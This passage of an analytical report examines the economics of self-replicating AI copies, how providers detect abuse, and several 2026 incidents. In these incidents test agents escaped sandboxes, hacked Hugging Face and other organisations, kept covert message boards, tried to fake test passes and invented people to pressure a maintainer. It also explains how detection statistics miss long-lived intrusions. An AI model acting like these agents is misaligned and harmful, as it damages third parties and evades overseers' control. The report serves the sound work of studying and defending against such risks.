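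This supports the argument in *The Agentic Clusterfuck* that a lone AI system could not compete with firms that can start the same kind of worker themselves. According to Phillips, the industry as a whole is selling AI for less than it costs to provide. An independent system needs no profit and could therefore charge less than a firm that does, but without investors it could not sell at a loss for long.

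Phillips also found that chip rents had risen while the price of output fell. Both changes hurt a system that carries its own weights, since it pays more for hardware and earns less for its work. A system that buys calls from a hosted model also earns less, but it pays less for those calls, which offsets some of the lost income. Market conditions in late 2026 therefore favored instruction-copying over weight-copying.

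Trials in which agents run small businesses come closer to measuring net income. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, a trial called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

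Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money. The same month, the *Wall Street Journal* described a similar agent that ran a vending machine in its newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. These models are now old, and their successors are probably better at business. The trials were easier than real self-support in that the agents had premises, starting money and a building full of curious customers. The agents also lost a good deal of money through haggling, which the Remote Labor Index does not test.

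### Rohlf's analysis and what has changed since 2024

The security researcher Chris Rohlf considered many of these questions before there was any data. In *AI Replication* (2024), Rohlf complained that warnings about replication rarely considered the economics. Rohlf did not believe in AI doom and treated the subject partly as a thought experiment, in which a replicating system might support itself through lawful work, cybercrime or the use of other people's machines.

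Rohlf thought that lawful work would probably bring in more than enough to keep an agent running and replicating, though not enough to train new models. An agent can work around the clock for fees too small for a person to live on. Cybercrime would pay far better. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, but expected crime to draw attention from police and security researchers that lawful work would not. The threat of arrest would probably not deter an AI system, because there is no way to penalize what Rohlf called "a large vector of numbers."

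Even so, Rohlf rated autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because no model at the time could break into well-secured systems in real time, or reason well enough to earn money and spend it on computing power. Both reasons are weaker now. In 2026, agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, and Palisade's agents installed working models on servers they had broken into, though those servers were easy targets. The rise in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that agents can do much more paid work, but nobody has shown one supporting itself.

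Renting an H100 was probably not much cheaper in November 2026 than two years before. In SemiAnalysis' index, it cost $3.91 an hour in the last quarter of 2024, when Rohlf was writing, and about $2.80 in early 2026. Sarı's median for November 2026 is $3.92. The two series use different methods, so the match between the 2024 and November 2026 figures is partly a coincidence. The same rent now buys much more, because the models that run on these chips are far more capable.

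Rohlf's optimism about lawful income is more justified for small models than for large ones. Rohlf estimated that a single well-paid job could bring in tens of thousands of dollars and pay for several months of computing. At late-2026 prices, $30,000 would rent eight H200s for 34 days or an RTX 4090 for seven years. Rohlf did not discuss competition from other AI systems, which may now be the biggest obstacle to earning money lawfully.

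### Lawful income

An AI system that paid for its computing power with money from honest work would do little ongoing harm and give people little reason to track it down. The main threat to its persistence would be running out of money. This is the clearest case in which persistence could be high and harm low.

However, it is hard for an AI system to earn money entirely lawfully, because it cannot sign a contract or own a company in its own right. If a person or firm does this on its behalf, somebody can cut off its money, and the replication is no longer really uncontrolled. If nobody does, the system has to pass for a person, which deceives its clients even when the work is good. Some of the work would also be bad. On one project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered a picture from an image generator instead of a render of its 3D model. A client who paid before checking would have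 lost money.

Lawful earnings also do not rule out one-off harm. A copy could work honestly for three years and then carry out an attack, with no sign of it beforehand in its financial records.

### Income from crime

A strong copy that had to steal the money to rent its computing power would cost its victims at least $885 a day, or $323,000 a year. A thousand such copies would cost them at least $323 million a year. By comparison, Emotet did damage on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars in total over several years. A thousand small copies on gaming cards would need only about $4.2 million a year. If they stole it, police might never connect the thefts to a single cause.

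In this case, measures that protect victims also reduce persistence. If banks and likely targets cut the system's criminal income by half, it can support only half as many copies. But this works slowly if the system has savings. One ransom of $5 million would pay for a strong copy for more than 15 years, or for a thousand copies for less than six days. A system with that much money could do all of its harm at the start and then run for years without committing another crime. So even here, ongoing harm need not grow steadily with copy-days, and a lack of new crimes does not show that a population got its money legally.

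Rohlf's $5 million is an average, and a few huge payments can raise an average well above the typical payment. The sum a criminal receives leaves out much of the damage, since victims also pay for repairs and lose business while their systems are down.

### Stolen computing power

An AI system that runs on stolen computing power harms whoever pays for that power. There are no published figures for AI systems that support themselves this way, but human criminals have long used stolen computing power to mine cryptocurrency, doing calculations that earn digital coins. Public payment records sometimes show how much these criminals earned, so researchers can compare their earnings with the victims' bills.

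In 2022, the security company Sysdig calculated that one campaign by a criminal group called TeamTNT cost victims $53 for every $1 the group made, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*. The group used more than 10,000 machines, which added about $430,000 to the victims' cloud bills, and Sysdig found $8,120 in the group's accounts. On average, each machine cost its owner up to $43 and earned the group at most about 81 cents. The group may have had accounts that Sysdig did not find, but even if Sysdig missed nine tenths of the money, the victims lost about five times what the group gained.

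If an AI system paid for its hardware by mining at Sysdig's ratio, earning the $885 daily rent for one strong copy would cost victims about $47,000 a day. The ratio does not apply to a system that runs directly on stolen chips, because it uses the computing power itself instead of mining with it. The victim then loses roughly the bill for those chips, which for eight H200s is about $885 a day at the median price and up to three times that at the most expensive provider.

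Criminals also use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models. A later report by Sysdig describes one victim whose bill reached $30,000 in three hours, and estimates that such a theft can cost more than $100,000 a day if nobody stops it. That much money would rent eight H200s for each of about 113 copies. Such a bill would be very conspicuous, so the total loss depends mainly on how soon the provider or the customer notices it.

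The owner's loss can be much smaller than the rental price if the machine would otherwise have been idle. An RTX 4090 uses up to about 450 watts, so running one all day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs its owner about $1.60 in electricity, compared with $11.52 to rent one. A small model on neglected home computers might therefore do very little damage per day, which would also make it less likely that anyone noticed.

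The table gives the minimum ongoing harm per copy-day, assuming each system gets all its computing power in one way and does no other damage.

| Source of support | Strong model, eight H200s | Small model, one RTX 4090 | What ends the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful work | Near $0 | Near $0 | Little ongoing harm to end |
| Crime that pays the rent | $885 | $11.52 | Stopping the crimes |
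| Stolen computing power | About $885 in a rented data centre | About $1.60 on an idle home computer | Removing the copies |

A real system might combine lawful income with theft. If a strong copy earned three quarters of its rent lawfully and stole the rest, it would do at least $221 of harm a day, or about $443,000 over 2,000 copy-days. The fall in AI prices could push systems toward theft, because a copy would have to replace each dollar of lost income or shut down. Cheaper AI labour would then leave fewer copies running but make the remaining copies more harmful.

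## How cloud and AI providers detect and end abuse

An AI system that can afford to rent computers can still lose access to them if the provider closes its account. Cloud and AI companies regularly close the accounts of human criminals. Their reports show how fast abuse begins and, less often, how long it goes on before anyone notices.

### What providers watch for

A sudden jump in a customer's spending or a sign-in from an unfamiliar place can mean that somebody has stolen the account. If a small shop's web server starts running at full power day and night, it may be mining cryptocurrency. Providers also hear from victims, who can often find out which company owns the internet address the attack came from. AI companies also have the text of requests, which may show what a customer is trying to do.

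The *Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) counts 31 million identity risk detections on an average day and the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers. If those engineers did nothing else, each would have to review nearly 900 detections a day. Software therefore has to make most decisions, and people see only a small share of the cases.

The provider's next step depends on whether the customer looks like the victim or the culprit. A victim usually gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem. Amazon, for instance, asks customers to answer an abuse notice within 24 hours and may block their servers or suspend their account if they don't. A suspected culprit is more likely to lose the account at once.

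Legal action is slower and much rarer. Microsoft sued members of a ring it calls Storm-2139 in a case that became public in January 2025. They had used customers' stolen credentials to sell access to Microsoft's AI services. A court let Microsoft seize one of the ring's websites. If an AI were replicating without human control, there would be nobody to sue, but a court could still order a company to hand over a web address or a server.

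### How fast abuse begins and how fast providers find it

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and combines data from Google's cloud with investigations by its security company, Mandiant. Microsoft's report covers July 2025 to June 2026. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* summarises more than 750 incidents that the security team Unit 42 reviewed in 2025. In December 2025, Amazon described a campaign in which criminals used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on its customers' accounts.

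| Source | What the clock measures | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | From first access to running miners | Within 10 minutes |
| BusinessWorld | Time attackers needed to take data | 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier |
| Microsoft | From the start of a container to the first attempt to exploit it | 5.3 hours (median) |
| Microsoft | From break-in to ransomware, for one criminal group | As little as 24 hours |
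| Google Cloud | From publication of a software flaw to the first miners | About 48 hours |
| Google Cloud | Time one spying operation went undetected | At least 18 months |
| Google Cloud | Time another spying operation kept its access | More than two years |

These figures measure different intervals. Google's 48 hours begin when a flaw becomes public, and the intruder may get in only near the end of them. Microsoft's 5.3 hours begin when a container (a packaged program on a server) starts running, and end with an attempt that may well fail. Amazon's 10 minutes and the ransomware group's 24 hours both measure how soon abuse follows a successful break-in, though 24 hours is that group's fastest time. Google measured this same interval in an older report, from November 2021, using a small sample of hacked cloud machines. In 58% of cases, mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds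 of the break-in.

An AI system would probably take longer to get started than a mining program, which is small. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to install a working model, but that is still far less than the 14 days Mandiant's clients typically took to discover an intruder in 2025.

Figures on closed accounts are harder to interpret. Microsoft says it blocks 1.6 million attempts to create fake accounts every hour, and that it stopped $4 billion of fraud between April 2024 and April 2025. If it blocked 99.9% of attempts, about 1,600 fake accounts an hour would still get through, and if it blocked 99.99%, about 160 would. The number of blocked attempts isn't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth, and it could rise because detection improved or because there were more attempts.

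AI companies tend to publish selected cases instead. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but one network can have many accounts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In mid-September it noticed a spying campaign that used Claude against roughly 30 targets. It traced the campaign over the next ten days, closing accounts as it found them, but the attackers had already got into a few targets.

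Humans chose the targets in both cases. Microsoft reports that attacks run largely by AI remain few, and that people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful degree. The published record therefore mainly covers how providers deal with human criminals who use AI.

### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to a hosted model, so anyone who has it can run the model at that customer's expense. METR (2026) published an account of the theft on 31 August.

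A METR researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a login. A bug in an app that AI had helped to write silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An outsider found the server, stole the key to METR's general account with an AI company that METR does not name, and used it for three weeks.

The stolen usage had a commercial value of about $600,000. It was not a direct loss, because the AI company had given METR the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The thief used an average of about $28,600 a day, which would rent enough chips for 32 copies of a strong open-weight model at the November 2026 median price.

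METR often runs very large tests, so heavy usage did not look strange. Its staff were also used to error messages about usage limits, many of which did not indicate a real problem. Not all staff could see on the internal dashboard when the AI company was rejecting requests for exceeding those limits. The credits were free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, METR also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

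A month before the theft, METR had described an automated system that escalates any security alert still unresolved after 12 hours. At the thief's average rate of spending, the thief would have used about $14,000 in 12 hours. But the system could escalate only existing alerts, and METR did not yet have alerts for unusual spending on its keys.

METR discovered the theft when it realised that the large increase in usage was not part of any evaluation. Staff traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down, replaced the keys on it and revoked the researcher's access. They also told the AI company. An outside security firm then checked METR's findings, and METR concluded that the thief had taken nothing beyond the one key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now reviews the security of any app a researcher wants to put online.

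By this account, the AI company learned of the theft from METR. The company could have disabled the key at any time during those three weeks, but apparently did not recognise the usage as theft. The thief's requests may have looked like another large evaluation by a trusted customer. METR does not say what the thief did with the models, so the $600,000 figure covers only the computing power used, not any harm to other people.

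In a second incident, in May, someone outside METR warned it that hackers were targeting it, and METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. Separately, an independent researcher reported a bug that exposed unpublished data. METR took the affected service offline and paid the researcher a reward. It found no sign that the hackers had discovered the bug.

### Who can switch off a copy

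An agent that copies only its instructions depends on the company that hosts its model. If the company closes an account, every copy using that account stops at once. In the population model, copies disappear one by one at a steady rate, so the model greatly overstates how well such a population would survive. A population of a thousand copies on one account might grow by 10% a day for a month and then stop entirely within a second.

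The company can also intervene without closing the account, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by capping what a customer can spend. Microsoft advises its customers to give each agent its own identity and a named person responsible for it. A separate identity should also make it easier to cut off one agent without locking out an employee.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control and may never learn that a copy exists, so someone else has to notice the copy and act.

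| Where the model runs | Who might notice | What would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the AI company's servers | The AI company, or the owner of a stolen key | Closing the account or cancelling the key |
| Open weights on a rented server | The cloud company, from payments, traffic or complaints | Suspending the server |
| Open weights on a compromised machine | The machine's owner or internet provider | Cleaning or disconnecting the machine |
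| Open weights on privately held hardware | The owner, or victims of what it does | The owner's decision, or a police seizure |

Defenders can still intervene fairly well when a system runs on a rented server, although a cloud company normally knows less about what a customer is doing than a model's host does. Compromised machines are harder to deal with because their owners are scattered and many barely monitor them, as Mozi's survival shows. If the hardware belongs to someone who wants the system to run, no provider can shut it down. The owner still can, so the replication is uncontrolled only if copies have spread beyond that hardware or the owner has stopped looking after it.

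The difference matters less while open-weight models are too weak to do much. Microsoft estimates that they are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. If that gap holds, each new level of attack capability is available only on servers that AI companies control for about seven months. After that, the companies can still ban their own customers, but people can get the same capability from open-weight models without being a customer of any AI company.

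### Rules on identifying customers

A provider that knows who its customers are can refuse to serve some of them and tell the police whom to look for. A customer account with no real person or organization behind it should stand out. The models in the 2025 *RepliBench* tests could not pass a simulated identity check, though those models are now old.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to supply AI chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in "countries of concern". These are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the rule also covers Macau. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, says the rule is meant to prevent these companies from training advanced models on American chips; it was not written with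 self-replicating AI in mind. The companies could not freely buy the chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad.

Data centres and chip exporters therefore have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement starts at 12 million in combined processing performance, a measure that reflects a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already served such companies above this level have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to obtain a licence.

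One copy of a strong open-weight model needs eight of these chips, or about 1% of the threshold. Renting 760 H200s, enough for 95 copies, would cost about $84,000 a day at the median price. Even that many copies would count toward the threshold only if customer records linked them to a company in one of the listed countries. The rule might still help indirectly, since a data centre required to check who owns its customers could find one with no real owner. But the rule gives data centres no particular reason to look closely at a small customer who appears to live in Canada.

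The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had included export controls on some model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. A separate chip rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, makes "know your customer" checks a condition of certain exports to China. These checks, too, are meant to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

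The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from January 2024, comes much closer to what is needed to address AI replication. It defines a customer as any individual or entity that contracts with a cloud provider for an account, regardless of how much computing power they use. It also covers anyone who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run identification programmes like those in other industries. The proposal responded to foreign hackers and to the training of large AI models for malicious purposes, but a check on every new account would also affect an AI system that tried to open one.

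Identity checks apply when someone opens an account. They would not have prevented the METR theft, because the customer was genuine and well known to the AI company. They also do nothing about compromised machines, whose owners are not renting them out. Identity checks would therefore mainly hinder systems that pay for their own computing power, which are also the ones most likely to do little ongoing harm.

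### Why detection times are too short

Statistics on detection times include only intrusions that somebody has already detected. Suppose 1,000 intrusions begin on 1 January. Six hundred last 10 days, 300 last 100 days and 100 last two years, and each ends when the victim discovers it. A report at the end of the year would include only the first 900 and give an average of 40 days, although the true average is 109 days.

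The 100 missing intrusions account for 67% of all the days that intruders spent inside, but leaving them out doesn't change the median, which is 10 days in both cases. Ongoing harm depends on the total number of days, so a report can give the correct median and still miss most of the harm.

The problem would largely disappear if the number of new intrusions were the same every year and victims eventually found all of them. Each year's report would miss some long intrusions that had just begun but include others that began in earlier years. The reported times would be too short if attacks were becoming more frequent, because recent cases would outnumber old ones, or if victims never found some of the intruders.

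The first published detection times for uncontrolled AI copies will be short whether or not defenders are good at finding them, because no copy can have gone undetected for longer than such copies have existed. If the first had appeared in January 2026, a report that December could not include a detection time longer than 12 months.

The figures also depend on who collects the cases. In Google's own cloud, intruders got in through software flaws in 44.5% of cases. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud intrusions from the same six months, flaws accounted for only 2%, and problems with identity for 83%. Google warns that its data reflect only a subset of what it observed. Part of the difference is probably that companies hire Mandiant when they have lost something valuable. Attempts to take data featured in 73% of Mandiant's cases, while only 5% involved intruders who used the victim's systems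 to support other attacks. An AI copy that quietly used a few idle chips might never lead anyone to hire investigators.

Researchers can sometimes compare two detection methods to estimate how many cases both have missed. Suppose billing alerts find 60 stolen accounts and victims' complaints find 40, with 20 accounts on both lists. Complaints have found a third of the accounts that billing alerts found. If they have also found a third of all stolen accounts, there must be 120 in total. The two methods together have found 80, so they have missed 40. This works only if the two methods are independent. Accounts that spend little and bother no one are likely to be missing from both lists, so the true number would probably be higher than 120.

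Providers could also plant harmless test cases in their own systems and record how many their staff found and how soon. Because they would know how many cases they had planted, they could count the ones staff missed, which ordinary statistics leave out. The results would apply only to cases that resembled the tests.

### Removing a system and limiting its damage

A provider can limit the damage an intruder does even if it is slow to remove them. A thief had a key stolen from METR for three weeks, but the key gave access only to public models because METR kept sensitive data and access to unreleased models behind separate barriers. METR investigated and concluded that the thief reached neither. This is some evidence that the barriers worked, although METR does not report whether the thief tried to get past them.

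Spending had no such barrier, so the financial damage grew with time. If METR had found the theft after one day, the thief would have used about $28,600 at the average rate. A hypothetical limit of $2,000 a day would have held the total to $42,000 over the full three weeks, saving nearly as much as early discovery without anyone having to notice the theft. KPMG recommends immediate alerts about unusual spending for similar reasons, though an alert, unlike a limit, saves money only if somebody reads it and acts. KPMG cites a developer who faced an $82,000 bill after somebody stole a key to Google's Gemini models.

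Removal often comes too late to prevent one-off harm. If an intruder needs 72 minutes to take a company's data, a company that finds intruders after 14 days is about 280 times too slow. Finding them in one day would greatly improve persistence statistics, but the data would still be gone. Closing the extortionist's Anthropic account did not restore the privacy of the organisations already robbed, though it may have protected others.

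The two aims can require different deadlines. For example, Google recommends that companies put temporary protection in place against a new software flaw within 24 hours and fully repair it within 72. In the cases Google observed, miners arrived after about 48 hours. A company that met the 24-hour deadline would have had a good chance of keeping miners out, while one that met only the 72-hour deadline might still have had to remove one.

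## AI agent incidents of 2026 that caused harm without lasting copies

In 2026, several AI developers and a government institute discovered that agents they were running had attacked real organisations. They mostly found out days or months later, after the damage was done. Like medical case reports, these incidents are useful for learning about such attacks, but not for estimating how common they are.

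### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented incident. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For that investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

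OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on hard tasks for a long time. OpenAI calls this trait persistence, a different sense of the word from surviving attempts at removal. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is commercially available.

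Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
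| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the server; OpenAI found that agents had taken it over, and replaced it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and agents soon had internet access and a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which then locked them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to suspect its own agents |
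| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version of the research model, which it had missed at first |

About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that reached its users.

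The two reports differ on why the agents did it. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that many agents had already concluded their task was impossible, and that they mainly hoped to learn how the test was scored so they could fake a pass. As far as METR could tell, the check they were trying to get around did not exist, so they could have got a passing score without attacking anyone.

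Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got hold of its internal data. OpenAI took nine days to suspect that its agents were responsible. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

The models ran on computers under OpenAI's control the whole time, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment, or prevented it by stopping the test on 27 June. OpenAI may have ended most of the attack by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but does not know what it was.

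When OpenAI did react, it took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, from the alert at 12:03 on 19 July until 17:37. In that time, agents gained full control of a machine that hosted one of OpenAI's internal services and took over part of the test's own infrastructure. OpenAI could still shut the test down, but an agent that controls the infrastructure it runs on is a step closer to being hard to stop. OpenAI needed another ten days to find and shut down every version of the research model it was looking for.

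### Tests that reached real organisations

In the other tests, agents did not have to break out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, using seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of these runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

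AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It could do this alone because the agents were working on its own virtual machines. It needed GitHub's cooperation to clear up what the agents had left on GitHub, which hosts the software project.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They seem to have come from nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a Mythos agent would take such actions if it started from scratch.

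Anthropic began looking through its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside testing firm, they did have it. Three organisations suffered intrusions:

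- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
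- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either. By the time anyone knew about the April runs, presumably nothing from them was still running.

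Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August but did not name the company its model had hacked. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular had again given a model internet access by mistake. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions whether Meta had adequate real-time detection. Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the victim's internal systems. According to Transformer, an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests. Willison quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another Irregular test in May.

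### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government data portal. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the case to 18 June and says the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines. The agent got past repeated blocks into closed parts of the Medicare statistics service and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

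The damage from the OpenAI agent's hack of Medicare seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

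Albanese made the breach public in late September, about 14 weeks after it happened. He thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The government may have contributed to the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found signs of delays in its own emails and texts. Those 14 weeks are only an upper limit on how long the breach went unnoticed, because OpenAI could have known about it well before September.

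### Whether any copy ran beyond its developer's reach

| Case | Date | Main harm | Time until those running the agents noticed | Where the agents ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Theft of credentials, data and code | 9 days | OpenAI's research systems |
| AISI | 25–28 July | None found | Up to 3 days | AISI's virtual machines |
| Anthropic | From April | Theft of credentials, access to company data | About 3 months for the earliest | Test systems of Anthropic and Irregular |
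| Meta | Disclosed 5 August | Changes to a company's systems | Unclear | A test run with Irregular |
| Medicare portal | June | Access to non-public files | Unclear | Presumably OpenAI's systems |

None of these accounts describes a copy of a model running where its developer could not reach it. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three cases. OpenAI's fairly detailed list of what its agents took does not include model weights. METR did not check this, because the extent of the security breach was outside the scope it had agreed with OpenAI.

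Two cases came closer than the others to leaving lasting copies. OpenAI's agents installed small programs on Hugging Face's machines to receive commands, and the package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 computers that Anthropic did not control. Neither the programs nor the package contained a model. The programs at Hugging Face were much like copies of Conficker, except that their operators were AI agents on OpenAI's computers. Once those agents stopped, the programs received no more commands.

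In the earlier formula for total harm, the number of copy-days beyond the developers' reach was zero, so all of the harm was one-off. An assessment that counted only surviving copies would have rated the theft of Hugging Face's code as harmless.

The models had little reason to make lasting copies, so the absence of such copies doesn't show that they couldn't make them. Their recorded reasoning was about passing a test, and an agent that passes a test has no further use for a copy of itself. Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help other agents. Laboratory tests in which researchers told agents to replicate are better evidence of ability than these incidents.

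### Messages that outlasted the agents

The agents' practice of leaving each other messages survived OpenAI's first clean-up. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which erased the existing messages. Within about two days of the restart, agents were leaving messages again by a different method. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes this as the agents re-creating the board.

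If the old messages were gone, the new agents cannot have learned from them to use improvised channels. OpenAI found that the research model had been in training while an earlier board existed, and that training had reinforced the use of such channels. The tendency was therefore probably in the model's weights, which replacing a server would not change.

The second board's messages and files stayed on OpenAI's server after most of the agents that had written on it stopped on 12 July and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. METR saw signs that a later group of agents found the board and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found keys that the earlier agents had left there and used them to regain administrator access, which did not require any agent to keep running in the meantime.

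This hardly counts as persistence by the definition used so far, because individual agents came and went. Their work remained, and each new agent that read the notes could continue it. For example, the agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then gave out work that reached hundreds of others. At AISI, an agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

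This is close to instruction-copying, except that notes on a server cannot start an agent. OpenAI launched the agents, tens of thousands of them, so it alone controlled the copying rate. If it had launched no more, the notes would have been harmless text, at least until somebody else found the keys in them. Because it did launch more, responders had to stop each group of agents and also remove what the group had left behind. On 20 July they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

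For defenders, the number of running agents can therefore be a misleading measure of whether a problem is over. Notes from earlier agents helped later ones, as in Anthropic's experiments with small models. OpenAI's staff had an example of this on their own server, but by the company's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant until later.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

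Much of the press described these agents as having gone rogue. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that this description obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. On this view, people gave the agents hacking tasks, removed their safeguards and left them with access they should not have had. In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar point about the Anthropic cases, and worries that such language suits AI companies because it makes them seem less responsible for what they build.

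AISI had never told an agent to deceive anyone, and said this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception so clearly "without specific prompting". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought it significant that agents from several developers had chosen routes that nobody authorised. He said the companies still cannot prevent this, even though they have every commercial reason to do so.

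AISI's report partly supports both sides. The agents were neither told to deceive people nor told not to, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. METR found that some agents at OpenAI recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined the attack anyway.

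Mitchell's argument fits the hacking tests well but the Medicare case badly, because nobody asked that agent to hack anything. Nobody had asked for hacking on 8 May either, when an OpenAI agent made the first known attempt to get around its internet block through the internal server. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet whose source files it could not open. In both cases the permitted way to do the task was blocked, as it was, or seemed to be, in many of the hacking tests. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior", meaning that the person gets what they asked for by means they would never have agreed to. This seems to fit the evidence better than "rogue" does.

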